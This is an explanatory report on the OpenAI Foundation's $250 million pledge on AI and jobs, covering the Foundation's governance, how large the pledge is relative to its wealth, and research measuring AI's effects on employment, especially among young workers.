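# The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million pledge for workers and economies facing AI disruption

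## What was promised, and by whom

The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. On 27 May 2026 the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to measuring how artificial intelligence (AI) changes the economy, supporting workers and communities through the disruption, and finding ways to share the gains. Divya Siddarth and Wojciech Zaremba announced the pledge in *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, published on the Foundation's website, and said that its first initiatives would follow "later this year".

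Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, spent more than a decade at the company and left in March 2026 to run the Foundation's work on "AI resilience", according to Alex Heath's *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* (2026). The Foundation uses the term to mean society's ability to cope with the risks of AI. Zaremba told Heath that even the safest models would not solve the problem of lost jobs.

### The three areas of work

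Siddarth and Zaremba base their case on uncertainty, without forecasting how many jobs AI will remove. They say that nobody knows how far or how fast the change will go, that its pace leaves less time than usual to respond, and that a mistake would have serious consequences. The Foundation therefore wants to start funding institutions and policies now that people can test, revise and expand.

Their heading "Understanding the shift" covers measurement and forecasting. Its central question is who receives the value that AI creates. That value could reach workers as wages, firms as wider margins, consumers as lower prices, governments as tax, or owners of capital as economic rent, which is income above what it takes to keep a resource in its present use, such as profit from market power. Official statistics measure some of these routes better than others. If the benefit comes mostly as digital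 goods, income figures will miss it. If the labor share (the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits) falls, workers may lose bargaining power and gross domestic product may become a poorer guide to how people are doing.

Much existing research measures exposure, or how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. A high exposure score does not mean that jobs disappear. Siddarth and Zaremba say research on which tasks AI could automate is useful but incomplete, because the outcome also depends on how employers bundle tasks into jobs, whether new roles appear alongside the automated ones, and how firms and states reorganize. They want more countries to have equivalents of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, which tracks jobs and wages, and of an updated O*NET, the US database of what each occupation involves. They also promise evaluations of how AI can help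 people in different places, most urgently in low- and middle-income countries.

"Supporting the transition" covers the near term and would mainly benefit displaced workers, people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own because the work has gone. They may need income while they search, easier access to unemployment insurance, help applying their experience in a new role, and wage-loss insurance, which replaces part of the lost wages if they take a lower-paid job. Siddarth and Zaremba are unenthusiastic about retraining and say the evidence for it is mixed. They also want workers to have a say in how AI enters the workplace, public agencies to have the means to run whatever programs governments adopt, and people with little access to lawyers, doctors or financial advisers to have AI tools that provide some of the same help.

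They concede that none of that is designed for a world in which automation accelerates, gains concentrate sharply or much less income comes from wages. "Building economic security" is meant for that world. Its options for raising revenue include shifting taxes from labor toward capital and economic rents, taxing windfall profits, and creating public wealth funds, which are investment funds that a state owns for its people, as in Norway and Alaska. Tax rates or dividends might adjust automatically to indicators such as labor's share of income. The gains could be distributed as income, shares of capital, public services, public works jobs or access to computing power. The Foundation is also interested in simulations in which many AI agents model how an economy might develop.

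The Foundation commits itself more firmly to some items than to others. It says it "will fund" evaluations and pilots, and that it will invest in the capacity of public institutions and support research infrastructure. It mentions wage-loss insurance only among the things people "may need", and describes the tax proposals and wealth funds as "worth studying". A reader could fairly hold the Foundation to paying for studies and trials, but much less easily to providing any particular benefit for workers.

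The Foundation plans to use the money for grants, partnerships and direct work, meaning projects run by its own staff. The grants include open calls, which are public invitations to apply under published criteria. The announcement is unclear about how much of the $250 million will go to outside organizations. Its opening lists direct work among the uses of the sum, while its conclusion assigns the sum to outside organizations and mentions the Foundation's team alongside them. Soni and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that recipients would include a wide range of organizations besides nonprofits. The announcement contains no scheme under which an individual worker could apply for help.

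### The nonprofit and its company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger research efforts, and the subsidiary soon grew larger than the nonprofit. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to tax filings cited in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026), by Thalia Beaty of the Associated Press. The nonprofit still governed the subsidiary and had a right to any profits above a cap on investors' earnings.

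In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to separate its business from its nonprofit. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit firm with a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would no longer control it and would become an ordinary charity for health care, education and science. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, had already opened a review that October after news of such a conversion, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was also examining the plan. After both offices pressed OpenAI, it agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

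The restructuring that followed, which OpenAI calls its recapitalization, closed on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and investors, employees and the Foundation now hold ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value together. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the company after the restructuring, a stake then worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. The Foundation also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

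The Foundation holds only 26% of the company but controls it through a special class of share, the Class N common stock. Under the California Attorney General's (2025) agreement with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and can remove them, for as long as it holds this stock. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval before it changes its mission, sells material assets or issues more Class N shares. Only the Foundation's board can decide to give up the Class N shares.

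The Foundation's legal power over the company is real, but it is qualified in two ways. First, Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition critical of the change, points out that the power to dismiss directors is not exclusive. A two-thirds vote of shareholders can also remove them, though the other shareholders can remove no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Second, the people who would have to use the Foundation's power are mostly on the company's board too. Bret Taylor chairs both boards, and Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, sits on both. At the closing, the computer scientist Zico Kolter was the only Foundation director who was not on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano also joined only the Foundation's board in September 2026, as the OpenAI Foundation announced. *OpenAI Report Card*, which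 was written by critics, counted eleven Foundation directors that October, which leaves nine with seats on both boards.

### What the attorneys general required

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in the recapitalization because they oversee charities. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case everyone. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in that state. Both agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

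Most of the list protects the Foundation's control and the mission. The company must keep the same mission as the Foundation, and on safety and security its directors may consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, can order the company to hold back a model. California must receive 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a new mission, weaker Class N rights or a move of either headquarters out of the state. The company must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026) has asked the company to confirm in that report that the Foundation's powers would survive an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public.

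One of the less noticed conditions requires the company to give the Foundation, free of charge, the services and resources it reasonably needs for its mission, including research, AI models and staff time. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This condition may be the most useful one for the economic program, which wants to model the economy with AI agents and learn how people use AI at work.

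The rule that directors must consider only the mission applies to safety and security questions, and neither attorney general's list of commitments places job losses under that heading. On other questions, directors may weigh the mission against what shareholders want. Neither attorney general set an amount the Foundation must give away, a deadline for giving it, or a cause it must support. California's agreement requires the board to carry out the Foundation's charitable purpose and leaves the rest to the board. No regulator required the Foundation to pledge the $250 million.

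### From $25 billion to $250 million

On the day the recapitalization closed, Taylor (2025) announced the Foundation's first large promise in *Built to benefit everyone*. The Foundation committed $25 billion to two causes: health and curing diseases, and technical solutions to AI resilience, which he compared to the cybersecurity industry that grew up around the internet. The promise did not include jobs, and Taylor gave no time frame, as Beaty noted.

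The economy became part of the Foundation's plans on 24 March 2026, when Taylor wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs and economic impact, AI resilience, and community programs. On jobs, Taylor said that the Foundation had begun talking to unions, small business owners, economists and others, that it intended to spend "substantial resources", and that more would follow within weeks. He named people to lead the work on life sciences and resilience, but he named nobody to lead the work on jobs and gave no figure for it. *Fortune* nonetheless ran Beaty's report under a headline that tied the whole $1 billion to jobs. The Foundation gave a figure for the economic program nine weeks later, in its May announcement.

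These three sums overlap, so adding them up would count some dollars twice. Taylor said that the $1 billion includes early spending toward the $25 billion. Siddarth and Zaremba do not say whether their $250 million belongs to either. The following week, Zaremba wrote in a note to *Resilience in the age of AI* that AI's economic effects are part of the wider resilience agenda, but that the Foundation is developing this work as a separate program because the economic transition is so large. In another note, he wrote that the $25 billion is reserved for AI resilience and life sciences. Most likely, the $250 million is separate from the $25 billion, and any of it the Foundation invests by March 2027 counts toward the $1 billion, but the Foundation has not confirmed this.

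Later descriptions add to the uncertainty. In an August 2026 recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation wrote that it was well on its way to the $1 billion, across areas "including" resilience, life sciences and civil society. It did not mention jobs. At the start of October, the foundation's home page listed the same three areas as its initial priority programs. "Including" leaves room for other areas, and an omission from a recruitment notice or a home page is weak evidence that a program has stalled, but Taylor had listed jobs second of four areas in March.

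The May pledge of $250 million is the first that the Foundation has devoted wholly to jobs and the economy, and in that narrow sense Soni and Seetharaman were right to call it "the first such commitment." In September 2025, before the recapitalization, *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (Taylor, 2025) described a $50 million fund for community groups, with "economic opportunity" as one of its three areas, and $40.5 million in grants went out that December. The Foundation also announced $100 million for life sciences in April 2026.

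Reuters quotes the Foundation as calling the cost of getting the transition wrong "profound", but the word on the Foundation's own page is "immense". The difference is minor, and a late edit would explain it. Heath's description of the money as being for "researching" economic futures matters more, because research is only part of what Siddarth and Zaremba describe.

### What the announcement leaves open

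Siddarth and Zaremba do not divide the $250 million among the three areas. That is a large gap, because the areas differ greatly in cost and in whom they reach. If most of the money went to statistics and forecasting, the Foundation would be a major patron of economists, and few displaced workers would notice. If most of it went to wage-loss insurance pilots, many more displaced workers would notice, and economists would receive much less. Either split would be consistent with the announcement, as would almost any division between the United States and the rest of the world, since the ambition is global and no country has a stated share.

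The Foundation has set no deadline for spending the money. The only date it has given is for announcing its first initiatives, and an initiative could be a call for proposals that pays out nothing for months. The word "initial" implies that more money may come, but the Foundation hasn't said under what conditions.

Siddarth and Zaremba also don't say how many workers they hope to help, in which occupations, or by how much. They do say the support programs should be judged by whether people end up with better and steadier work, broader capabilities and more real choices. They ask for rigorous evaluation but don't name a method. The obvious candidate is the randomized trial, in which a lottery decides who enters a program, so that researchers can attribute later differences between those who got in and those who didn't to the program. Such trials suit job-search help or wage-loss insurance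 well enough, but it is hard to see how anyone would run one on a national wealth fund.

The last omission, and the one applicants would have noticed first, is how the grants would be awarded. The announcement invites "ambitious work" and ideas the Foundation has not thought of yet, and asks the public to describe what they are seeing in their own jobs and communities. It includes no selection criteria or range of grant sizes, and does not specify who would choose the recipients.

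## Working out how large the pledge is

The $250 million is a large part of what the Foundation planned to spend in a year but a tiny part of what it owns. How large it seems also depends on whether it is treated as money to share among people who have lost their jobs or as a research budget.

### The Foundation's plans and its wealth

The pledge equals 25% of the Foundation's one-year, $1 billion plan of March 2026. The pledge has no deadline, however, so the economic program would account for 25% of a $1 billion year only if the Foundation spent the whole pledge in that year. If the Foundation spread the money evenly over five years, it would spend $50 million a year, or 5% of that plan. The pledge equals 1% of the $25 billion commitment of October 2025, though that commitment probably does not include it.

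The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the recapitalization, so the pledge equals 0.19% of the stake. The whole company was worth about $500 billion ($130 billion divided by 0.26). The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* mistakenly gives $130 billion as the value of the whole company. Taking 26% of that figure would give a stake of $34 billion and make the pledge look almost four times as generous.

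Newer figures make the proportion smaller. At the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares ($140.2 billion) and rights to further shares ($26.8 billion), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The rights are presumably the Foundation's long-term warrant, which it cannot spend today, so $140.2 billion is the better measure of its current resources.

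CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* (2026) reported that the company was worth $852 billion by June 2026. A 26% stake would be worth $221.5 billion, but the Foundation's percentage shrinks whenever the company issues new shares, an effect called dilution. Dilution can leave the value of the Foundation's stake unchanged. If the company is worth $752 billion and sells $100 billion of new shares at a fair price, it is then worth $852 billion because it holds the investors' cash. The Foundation's stake falls from 26% to 23% of the company but is still worth $195.5 billion. Shares issued to employees as pay bring in no cash, so they cost the other shareholders something.

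Not For Private Gain estimated the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026. If that estimate is based on the June valuation, it implies a holding of about 23.5%. The table also includes a case in which dilution has cut the holding to 20%.

| Measure of the shareholding | Value | Pledge as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Shares at the recapitalization, October 2025 | $130 billion | 0.19% |
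| Shares at the end of 2025 | $140.2 billion | 0.18% |
| Shares and rights at the end of 2025 | $167 billion | 0.15% |
| 26% of the June 2026 valuation | $221.5 billion | 0.11% |
| 20% of the June 2026 valuation | $170.4 billion | 0.15% |
| Critics' estimate, September 2026 | about $200 billion | 0.13% |

The exact amount of dilution hardly matters here. For a person with $100,000, an equivalent pledge would be between $110 and $190. A 1% move in the share price would change the value of a $200 billion holding by $2 billion, eight times the pledge.

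### Turning shares into grants

Most of the Foundation's wealth exists on paper, as the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) points out. The Foundation could give away OpenAI shares, but a job center can't pay its staff with them and a small nonprofit would have trouble selling them, so in practice its grants need to be in cash.

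The Foundation could raise the money by selling shares to an investor in a private deal, selling them back to the company, or joining a tender offer, in which buyers offer a set price to many existing shareholders at once. It could also borrow against its shares, or the company could donate money.

The Foundation can't sell its shares as quickly as a foundation that owns a range of listed stocks. Private companies often restrict who may buy their shares, and US securities law limits the resale of shares not registered for public sale. An IPO would create a public market, but large holders usually agree not to sell for some months afterwards, and a very large seller can push the price down.

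These are good reasons why the Foundation could not give away $50 billion next year, but they don't explain much about a pledge of $250 million. If its stake is worth $200 billion, the Foundation would need to sell one share in 800 to raise the whole amount. Selling ordinary shares should not weaken its control either, since that control comes from the Class N stock.

It is harder to say how many of its shares the Foundation should sell. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 organizations, wants it to diversify in case AI valuations collapse. Taylor sees the tie to the company as an advantage, because the Foundation gains when the business does. Holding the shares has paid off so far, as their reported value rose by about $10 billion, or forty times the later pledge, between the recapitalization and the end of 2025.

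That record covers a short and favorable period. In December 2026 EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and that the quarter was running nearly 20% below internal projections. Because the pledge is fixed in dollars, the Foundation would have to sell more shares if their price fell, to cover any part of the pledge it did not already hold in cash.

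### Why the 5% rule does not apply

US law requires private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company, to pay out roughly 5% of the value of their investments each year. Grants and some running costs count toward that total. The rule exists so that money that received a tax break reaches charitable work instead of accumulating.

Despite its name, the OpenAI Foundation is legally a public charity, a category with no such minimum. The nonprofit filed its 2024 accounts on the form for organizations other than private foundations. Those accounts cover the year before the recapitalization, and some commentators have since speculated that the recapitalization turned it into a private foundation. The legal scholar Ellen Aprill concludes in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?* that it still qualifies as a public charity.

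If the foundation were reclassified as a private foundation, a 5% payout on a stake of $200 billion would be $10 billion a year. The $250 million pledge would cover about nine days of that. Reclassification would also threaten the shareholding, because a private foundation and its insiders generally may not own more than 20% of a company's voting stock.

Not For Private Gain compares the Foundation's planned spending with the 5% rule, although the rule does not bind the Foundation, and notes that the $1 billion plan is below 1% of the stake. The coalition also argues that the Foundation should spend quickly if its leaders believe Altman's stated expectation that the company will have a system he would call artificial general intelligence by the end of 2026. Waiting would allow a growing stake to fund larger grants later. That is a more persuasive reason to wait when the problem is a disease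 that will still need a cure in ten years than when it is job losses that the Foundation itself expects to leave little time for a response.

### What the nonprofit has actually given

Until recently the nonprofit gave away very little. OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 lists $7,610,333 in grants, up from $2,641,712 the year before. It also lists one employee and $691,271 in income, nearly all from investments. The grants went to AI safety research and projects labeled "economic empowerment" in the filing. The nonprofit had also sponsored an earlier study of basic income, so the new economic program has some precedent, on a much smaller scale.

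The Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to EconoTimes. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), on a Chinese news site, gives the same total and says the Foundation's holdings were disclosed in a tax filing obtained by *The New York Times*. Nearly all of the money was given in a December 2025 round, reported in Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025), that gave $40.5 million to 208 nonprofits, or about $195,000 each on average. Don Howard, who runs the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that this was "an embarrassingly small amount of money" given OpenAI's resources.

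The nonprofit's accounts also show that little of its wealth was available to spend. At the end of 2024 it reported total assets of $14.7 million, although it already controlled one of the world's most valuable startups. The accounts evidently recorded its interest in the business at far below market value. If it paid the 2025 grants in full that year, it spent nearly three times the assets on its books in January, so most of the cash must have arrived during the year.

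Giving grew much faster in 2026. 凤凰网 reported that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grant commitments and paid out several hundred million dollars in the eight months to early December. These figures are too recent to come from the 2025 tax filing, and they cover all the Foundation's causes, so they do not show how much of the $250 million has been paid out. If approvals count as investment, the Foundation reached its $1 billion minimum about four months early. The $1 billion is 24 times its total for 2025, but 0.5% of a $200 billion stake.

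The economic pledge is large compared with the foundation's past giving, equal to about six years at the 2025 rate or 33 years at the 2024 rate. But grant totals are an incomplete measure of this charity. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Beaty that tax forms are a poor way to capture what OpenAI does, and that whether its products serve humanity matters as much as whether its wealth goes to charity.

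### Dividing the money among displaced workers

Between 2021 and 2023, about 2.6 million people in the US lost jobs they had held for at least three years because their workplace closed or moved, their position was cut, or there was too little work, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Sharing $250 million among them would give each person about $96. Sharing it among only the average number who lost such jobs each year, about 870,000, would give each person about $290. Both amounts are less than a week's pay in most full-time jobs.

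The pledge is also small compared with public spending. Unemployment insurance, which the states run under federal rules, pays out tens of billions of dollars a year even when unemployment is low. The pledge would cover about three days of benefits at a rate of $30 billion a year. Federal grants for retraining laid-off workers and helping them find jobs were far smaller, at more than $1 billion a year in the early 2020s, but the whole pledge would have paid for less than three months of them.

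These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the Foundation, because they count workers displaced for every reason, and nobody knows how many lost their jobs to AI. If the program had to support only 100,000 people, it would have $2,500 for each, enough for some help with a job search or a short course. With a million people it would have $250 for each, and with ten million, $25. The Foundation also wants to work worldwide, which leaves less for American workers. The pledge is too small to serve as a benefit fund for everyone whom AI puts out of work, on any plausible count of them.

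### What a sum this size can buy

Siddarth and Zaremba want to turn ideas into "testable designs" that specify who would pay, which institution would run the program, what could go wrong and what evidence would show that it works. They do not propose a benefit fund, and governments would have to pay for any version that reached millions of people.

The economics of research make this a reasonable use of a small sum. The cost of a randomized trial depends on how many people take part, and that number hardly changes with the size of the population that might eventually benefit. A standard rule of thumb for the number needed in each group is

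n ≈ 16 × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of people who would find work without the program and d is the smallest improvement the researchers want to be able to detect. If half would find work anyway and the aim is to detect a rise of three percentage points, each group needs about 4,400 people. Paying $10,000 to everyone in the group that receives help would cost $44 million. The pledge could fund five such trials and leave about $28 million for staff and surveys. The same five trials would be just as informative in a country with one million displaced workers as in one with ten million, provided the participants resembled the rest.

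The possible return is large because making a $30 billion program deliver 1% more value would be worth $300 million a year, more than the entire pledge. Data can have a similar effect if it helps governments send money to the places that need it.

The gain then depends on whether governments act on the results. If the chance of a government adopting the improvement were one in ten, the expected gain would fall to $30 million a year and would take more than eight years to match the pledge. The Foundation can improve those odds by involving public agencies before a trial starts and by testing programs those agencies could afford to run, but it cannot make a legislature fund them. Trials are also slow, and one that follows people for two years does nothing for workers outside it who lose their jobs in the meantime.

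## Measuring and forecasting AI's effect on work

Exposure research, which Siddarth and Zaremba call "useful, but incomplete," covers only the first steps in measuring AI's effect on work. Researchers list the tasks in each occupation, judge which ones AI could do, find out which ones people actually give to it, and then look for changes in employment and pay. Years may pass between AI becoming able to do a task and anyone using it for that task.

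Public agencies supply much of the data. In the United States, O*NET lists the tasks of around 800 occupations, and the Current Population Survey, a monthly government household survey, records who is working and in what occupation. Both have weaknesses that help explain why the Foundation wants better versions. O*NET describes a typical member of an occupation, although two accountants may spend their days quite differently, and its lists lag behind when AI creates new tasks. The household survey reaches too few people to track small groups precisely, such as programmers in their early twenties. Siddarth and Zaremba want systems that also record where people live and their career stage, which matters a great deal in the evidence so far.

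### Scoring an occupation

Eloundou and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, produced the exposure ratings that many later studies use. They score a task 1 if a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, could by itself at least double the speed of the work. A task scores 0.5 if the model would need extra software to achieve that, and 0 otherwise. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, turns these ratings into a score for each occupation by weighting every task by the time it takes:

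exposure = sum of (share of working time × task score)

Here is the calculation for a customer service representative, with illustrative tasks and hours.

| Task | Hours a week | Score | Hours × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering routine written questions | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Writing up notes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Changing orders in the firm's own system | 12 | 0.5 | 6 |
| Settling disputes that need discretion | 8 | 0 | 0 |
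| Total | 40 | | 26 |

The score is 26 divided by 40, or 65%. Doubling the speed of a task saves only half the time it takes, so the score does not mean AI could save 65% of representatives' time, let alone replace 65% of them.

Anthropic's own measure, observed exposure, counts a task only if Claude users do enough of it for work. A task gets full weight if users hand it over completely and half weight if they work on it with Claude. Suppose users hand over the routine questions, write notes jointly with Claude and rarely use it to change orders. The representative's observed exposure is (16 + 2) ÷ 40, or 45%.

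In the real data the gap is often wider. By the theoretical measure, language models could speed up 94% of the work in computing and mathematical occupations, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, had none. Some tasks lag because of legal limits or because a person must check the result. For instance, Eloundou and colleagues give authorizing drug refills the top score, but Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

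Both measures give a skewed picture of what AI can do now. The theoretical ratings reflect the models of early 2023, before AI agents could work through long tasks with little supervision. The observed measure covers only one company's customers, so it excludes what people do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

In June 2026, Anthropic added a survey of about 9,700 Claude users to its Economic Index, a recurring study of how people use Claude (Anthropic, 2026). Respondents' estimates of how much of their work AI could do entirely on its own generally fell between the lower, observed measure for their occupation and the higher, theoretical one. Nearly six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share within a year. But people in computing made up about 30% of respondents, compared with 4% of American workers, so the survey is a poor guide to the whole workforce.

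### Why exposed occupations can grow or shrink

AI can make an occupation's work cheaper, which may attract more customers. Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand, ε, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. If labor is the only cost and firms pass all their savings on to customers, then

new employment ÷ old employment = A^(ε − 1)

where A is the new output per hour divided by the old.

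Suppose AI halves the time the representative spends on the two tasks that score 1. The same work then takes 30 hours instead of 40, so A is 4/3 and the price falls by 25%. If ε is 0.5, customers buy somewhat more, but not enough to keep everyone busy, so employment falls by 13%. If ε is 2, sales grow so much that employment rises by a third, even though the occupation's tasks and exposure score are the same.

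Firms may also keep their prices the same, in which case sales don't change, employment falls by 25%, and the savings become profit. The Foundation's question of who receives the value of AI therefore also concerns jobs.

Exposure scores also average over differences in how a job's tasks fit together, which can affect employment and pay. Anthropic cites a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which employment may change only once AI reaches every task in a job. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) cites an argument by Autor and Thompson that automating the easy parts of a job can reduce employment while raising pay, because the remaining work takes more expertise.

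### Comparing workers before and after

To estimate what AI did to employment, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. A common approach is to compare the change in a more exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period. Economists call this difference-in-differences:

estimated effect = (change in exposed group) − (change in less exposed group)

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. The result measures AI's effect only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI.

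Brynjolfsson and colleagues made this kind of comparison using records from ADP, the largest payroll processor in the United States. Their main sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by theoretical exposure to AI and split them into fifths.

The sample shows no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment grew by about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the other three. That shortfall was 15% in data to July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

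The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, while young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave them. Programs that define their clients as displaced workers would therefore exclude young people who were never hired.

### What else could explain the gap

Several things besides AI could have held back young office workers just as it arrived. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. Remote work may have made it harder to train beginners and easier to send work abroad. Schooling suffered during the pandemic, which could have made new graduates less attractive to employers.

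Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations by adjusting for differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, using firms present in the data since 2018.

| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
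| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Accounting for interest rates makes almost no difference, though the measure of sensitivity to them comes from earlier rate changes that mostly affected goods industries. Leaving out computing occupations or technology firms also changes little, which counts against the tech hiring boom as a simple explanation. The pattern also appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, so offshoring and remote work are unlikely to be the whole explanation. But Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work explains much more of the pattern.

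The adjustment for education is the hardest to interpret. It cuts the gap roughly in half, and with all three adjustments the 95% confidence interval runs from about −19 to +3 points, so it no longer excludes zero. If pandemic schooling hurt graduates, the smaller estimate is better. But if AI hurt them because it is good at the written, standardized knowledge that colleges teach, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. The study's data do not show which explanation is right.

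Trends before ChatGPT add to the doubt. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It has since fallen about 30 points. About 13 of those points reversed the pandemic boom, and the other 17, lost after November 2022, took the exposed group below its starting point. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, also reports that with the broadest set of controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and that other causes probably drove the earlier part.

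ADP's data also covers only its clients, not the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services but differ on education, health and public administration. In those sectors, the survey shows exposed young workers doing much better than others, and recent changes to the survey's weights make its totals hard to compare over time.

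The best evidence that AI plays some part comes from how people use it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude users tend to hand over whole tasks. In the main estimate, each standard deviation increase in such use was associated with a fall of about 10%, while collaborative use showed no such pattern. Interest rates would not obviously produce that difference. AI probably explains part of the gap for young workers, but the evidence does not establish how much.

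### Denmark's adopters

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) measures which firms and workers actually used AI, whereas an exposure score shows that a firm could use it. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as accounting, teaching and software development, at 7,000 workplaces. They then linked the answers to official monthly records of earnings and hours.

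Danish workers who used AI chatbots earned more than similar workers who didn't, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it did not. Records show that both gaps existed before ChatGPT, though a survey taken at a single point in time might have attributed them to chatbots. After ChatGPT's release, users' earnings and hours changed by about as much as non-users', and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% in either direction. That holds even for people who used chatbots daily or reported saving more than an hour a day.

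Where employers promoted chatbots, around 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output or, for teachers, spotting homework written by AI. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation, and earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who did than for other employed Danes. But people often change occupation for better pay, so chatbots may explain little of the difference.

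Young workers' employment in exposed occupations also declined in Denmark. But firms that encouraged chatbot use did not cut young workers more than other firms did, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI was replacing them.

The comparison cannot detect an effect that reaches adopters and non-adopters alike. Firms that expected AI to do junior work soon, for example, might have stopped hiring juniors before adopting it. Humlum and Vestergaard looked for such spillovers in several ways and found little sign of them, but some of the checks concern earnings and total employment, so they are weaker evidence about hiring decisions made in anticipation of AI.

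### Where the studies conflict

The American and Danish studies both find little effect on workers as a whole and weak employment for the young in exposed occupations, but they differ on whether AI is the cause. The Danish records end in December 2024, when most people used AI as a chatbot, while the American shortfall widened by four points between July 2025 and June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot repeat the Danish test because ADP does not give them the names of its client firms. They could only compare states, and found the steepest declines where people use Claude most.

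Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research center, writing for Brookings, found that the mix of occupations in the US workforce was broadly stable over the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. One way to measure such change is to add up how much each occupation's share of employment has moved and halve the total. The result is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the old mix.

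That approach would catch a collapse in office work but could easily miss the fall in young workers' employment seen in the payroll data. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in ADP's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in their employment in those occupations is less than 0.5% of all jobs. Growth among older workers in the same occupations could hide it completely.

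Unemployment figures can also miss effects on young people. Anthropic found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers since late 2022, using a method that could detect a difference of about one percentage point. But the survey often lists no previous occupation for a young person looking for a first job, and someone who returns to college is not counted as unemployed. Anthropic also found that the rate at which young people started jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by 14% from its 2022 level, though this result was only just statistically significant.

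Other studies, cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), report mixed results. Johnston and Makridis found that, up to 2024, employment rose in sectors more exposed to AI. Tucker found that exposed industries hired fewer early-career workers, though part of that trend may predate ChatGPT. Both findings can be right, since a sector can grow while hiring fewer early-career workers.

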